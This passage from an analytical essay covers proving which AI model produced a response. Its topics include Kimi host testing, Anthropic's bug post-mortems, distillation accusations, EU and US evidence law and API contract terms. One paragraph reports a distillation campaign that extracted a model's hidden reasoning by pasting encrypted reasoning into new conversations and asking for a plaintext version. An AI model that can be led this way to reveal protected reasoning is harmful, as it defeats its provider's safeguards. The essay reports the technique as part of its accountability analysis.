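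It is hard to assign blame for the missing marker because neither side's original design was unreasonable on its own. Moonshot changed its template, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM. A proof that the host was running the K2 weights would have been valid even while four fifths of the tool calls were failing. A manifest covering the exact tokens the model received would have exposed the problem at once.

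Moonshot has since expanded the test into a set of six, which covers settings, images, long answers, tool calls and programming, and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* concludes that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores users reported. Moonshot's own service now refuses those settings. Moonshot also plans a public ranking of hosts, which should be useful, but it competes with the hosts it grades, and a dishonest host could recognise the published test questions.

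### Two post-mortems from Anthropic

When a developer hosts its own model, customers usually have to rely on the developer's account of what went wrong. In August 2025, some users noticed that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic acknowledged in *Model output quality* (2025) that one bug had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and that another had affected some requests to two models.

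InfoQ (2025) reported that a fuller investigation found three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted output on some of the company's TPU servers. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand or the time of day, but outsiders had no way to verify this.

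The next episode involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three product changes in March and April 2026, none of which affected the API or the model's weights. One changed the default amount of reasoning. Another, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt to make replies shorter. According to Anthropic, that line, combined with other prompt changes, reduced code quality, and the company removed it four days later. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems in its tests or through its staff's own use of the product.

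Receipts would have shortened both investigations if they had covered the whole manifest. Users could have sorted replies by manifest hash and noticed, for example, that many of the bad ones shared a hash that first appeared on 16 April. Receipts that covered only the weights would have shown no change in the second case and made the users' complaints look mistaken.

### Accusations of distillation

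Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models but usually forbid competitors from doing so.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The accounts Anthropic attributed to MiniMax moved nearly half their traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Just Security notes that OpenAI gave a US House committee a similar account of DeepSeek's conduct.

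In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several AI experts objected that he had offered no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot trained all of K3 on Fable's outputs, but they don't rule out its using some of those outputs in a short final stage of training, or using outputs from earlier Claude models.

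The third accusation came on 30 September in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company had found users extracting the hidden reasoning that its models write before they answer, by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asking the model to write it out in plain text. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that 4,000 users sent 16,000 such prompts on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence. It told Johnson that it was withholding details for security reasons.

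A proof of inference can't settle these cases. If Moonshot committed to K3's weights and proved that every reply came from them, the proofs would be valid whether or not Claude's outputs had helped produce those weights. The accusers' evidence is about who sent the requests, and even if it is all correct, it doesn't show what the recipients did with the answers. Fortune (2025) made the same point about an earlier accusation against DeepSeek, which OpenAI might find hard to prove without DeepSeek's internal data.

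Receipts might help slightly if a court ordered the accused company to hand over its training data. The accuser could hash each training example and look for the same hash in its own log of replies. A match would be good evidence that the text came from the accuser's model. But changing even a comma would prevent a match, and matches wouldn't show how much of the new model's ability came from the copied text.

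### Does proof of identity settle much?

Supporters of these methods have a good practical case. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that proving which version of a model is running drew considerable attention at the workshop and appears both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers also have a reason to want such proof, because it would reveal tampering by an insider. Constantin notes that customers of routing services could use it to confirm that they got the model they paid for. In the burst-pipe case, the router claimed that it only passed messages along, and the developer suspected that the host had compressed the model. Signed receipts would have tested the router's claim within minutes, and one matching rerun would have answered the developer's suspicion.

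Sceptics can reply that identifying the model is the easy part. In the Kimi and Claude Code disputes, the weights were right but customers still got bad results, and it was harder to work out which setting had caused them and who should have noticed. Even in the ending where the router cheated, the insurer needed hundreds more runs to connect the cheating with the mistake.

The sceptics are right about where the money goes, but ruling out a model substitution early saves a lot of wasted work, and the receipts needed to do so cost almost nothing. Full proofs are harder to justify for this purpose. A buyer who has to choose between paying for proofs and keeping complete inputs should keep the inputs, because without them nobody can test what caused the mistake, even if they are certain which model produced the output.

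### Liability and records in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date.

The Directive wouldn't help in the burst-pipe case because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data suffered by individuals, but not purely financial losses such as an unpaid claim. The owner would rely on the insurance contract, and the insurer on its contract with the builder. The situation would be different if a health insurer's assistant wrongly refused a treatment and the patient became more seriously ill.

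That patient would first have to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court could then order a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. It could also require the evidence in an easily understandable form, so a 135-megabyte proof file would need an explanation. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows they are likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

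The patient may therefore never need to prove which model answered. The suppliers are more likely to need that proof, because the patient can recover the full amount from any liable company, which then has to pursue the others under national law. A component's maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's maker. If the builder's prompt caused the defect, the technician's table would be the developer's best defence. The Directive does not cover a developer that gives its model away outside any commercial activity, but it does cover a company that builds a commercial product on that model.

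The AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance but doesn't mention handling claims, so the duties might never apply to the burst-pipe assistant.

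Even where the AI Act's logging rules apply, the logs may not be kept long enough. An injured person has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, starting when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company could delete its logs after six months and still meet the AI Act's minimum. The Act also does not require logs to be tamper-evident or to contain a hash of the model.

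The Act's rules for the supplier chain may be more useful. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties. The provider must have a written agreement with whoever supplies the model or other components, setting out the information and technical access the provider will receive. That agreement could cover receipts and manifests.

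Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, courts must presume that the date on a "qualified" electronic timestamp is accurate and that the data haven't changed since. For a qualified electronic seal, the company equivalent of a signature, they must presume that the data are intact and come from the named company. The provider of the timestamp or seal must be on an official list, so an ordinary receipt signed with the host's own key would not qualify. A court could still consider the receipt, but the insurer would have to show why it is reliable.

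### Records in a US court

In US federal courts, whoever offers a record as evidence must first show that it is what they claim it is. Since December 2017, two rules have let them do this without calling a witness. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate records. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify that a copy of data is genuine, usually by comparing hashes. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

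In the burst-pipe case, an engineer at the host could certify the system that issues receipts, and the insurer's expert could certify that its copy of the reply matches the hash in the receipt. The certificates deal only with authenticity. The router could still object that the record is irrelevant, or that the model name in it is a person's unproven statement and therefore hearsay. Courts generally don't treat data a machine generates by itself as hearsay, but someone at the host typed that name into a settings file. A manifest hash that the software computes from the loaded weights would be harder to challenge.

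Proposed Rule 707 would affect the technician's tests more than the receipts. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the standard for expert testimony, which calls for sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

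Under that rule, a party could not submit a fingerprinting program's finding that an endpoint was probably running another model without defending the program's error rates. That would be difficult with many existing tools. A zero-knowledge verifier might be easier to defend, since its makers can state its probability of error and, in FlashProve's case, provide a machine-checked proof of the mathematics. In a dispute over a large sum, the parties would probably call experts anyway, and the rule would then not apply.

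Losing records is less risky in federal court than under the European Directive. The court may tell a jury to assume that missing electronic data would have hurt the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit usually carries no penalty.

### What API contracts promise about the model

The evidence shows which model answered, but whether that was a breach depends on the contract. Providers make many of their promises about a model's identity in technical documentation, so a customer has to check whether the contract makes that documentation binding. Schmalbach's April 2026 survey shows how much latitude the documentation gives providers. Google advises most production applications to use a specific "stable" model, which usually doesn't change, and gives notice before it moves a "latest" alias to a new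 version. Anthropic ties its commitments for priority service to a specific model version. OpenAI may downgrade priority requests to its standard service when a customer's traffic rises too quickly, in which case it charges the lower price and reports the change in the reply.

According to OpenRouter's documentation, another model can answer if the main one is down or overloaded, or if it refuses the request because of content moderation. The customer pays for the model that answered, and the reply includes that model's name. If the burst-pipe builder had switched on a feature like this, the router could argue that Model S was a permitted fallback, but it would still have to explain why it charged for Model L.

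Standard API terms also tend to disclaim any promise that outputs are accurate, and to cap damages, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A builder that spends $2,000 a year on a router might recover no more than that, even with perfect proof of a substitution that led to hundreds of wrong rejections. Large customers can negotiate, and for them a few specific terms would be worth more than a general promise of quality:

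- The supplier will use only the model version with a stated manifest hash, or a fallback from a list in the contract.
- Every reply will carry the host's signed receipt, and a reply without one counts as a reply from the wrong model.
- Each company will keep its records and weights for as long as a claim is possible.
- If a dispute arises, a named technician will repeat the run, and the company whose account turns out to be wrong will pay for it.
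- The cap on damages will not apply to a substitution that the supplier concealed.

The insurer needs these terms in every contract along the supply chain. If a builder promises the insurer a particular model but has no such promise from its router, the builder will itself have to pay for any substitution the router makes.
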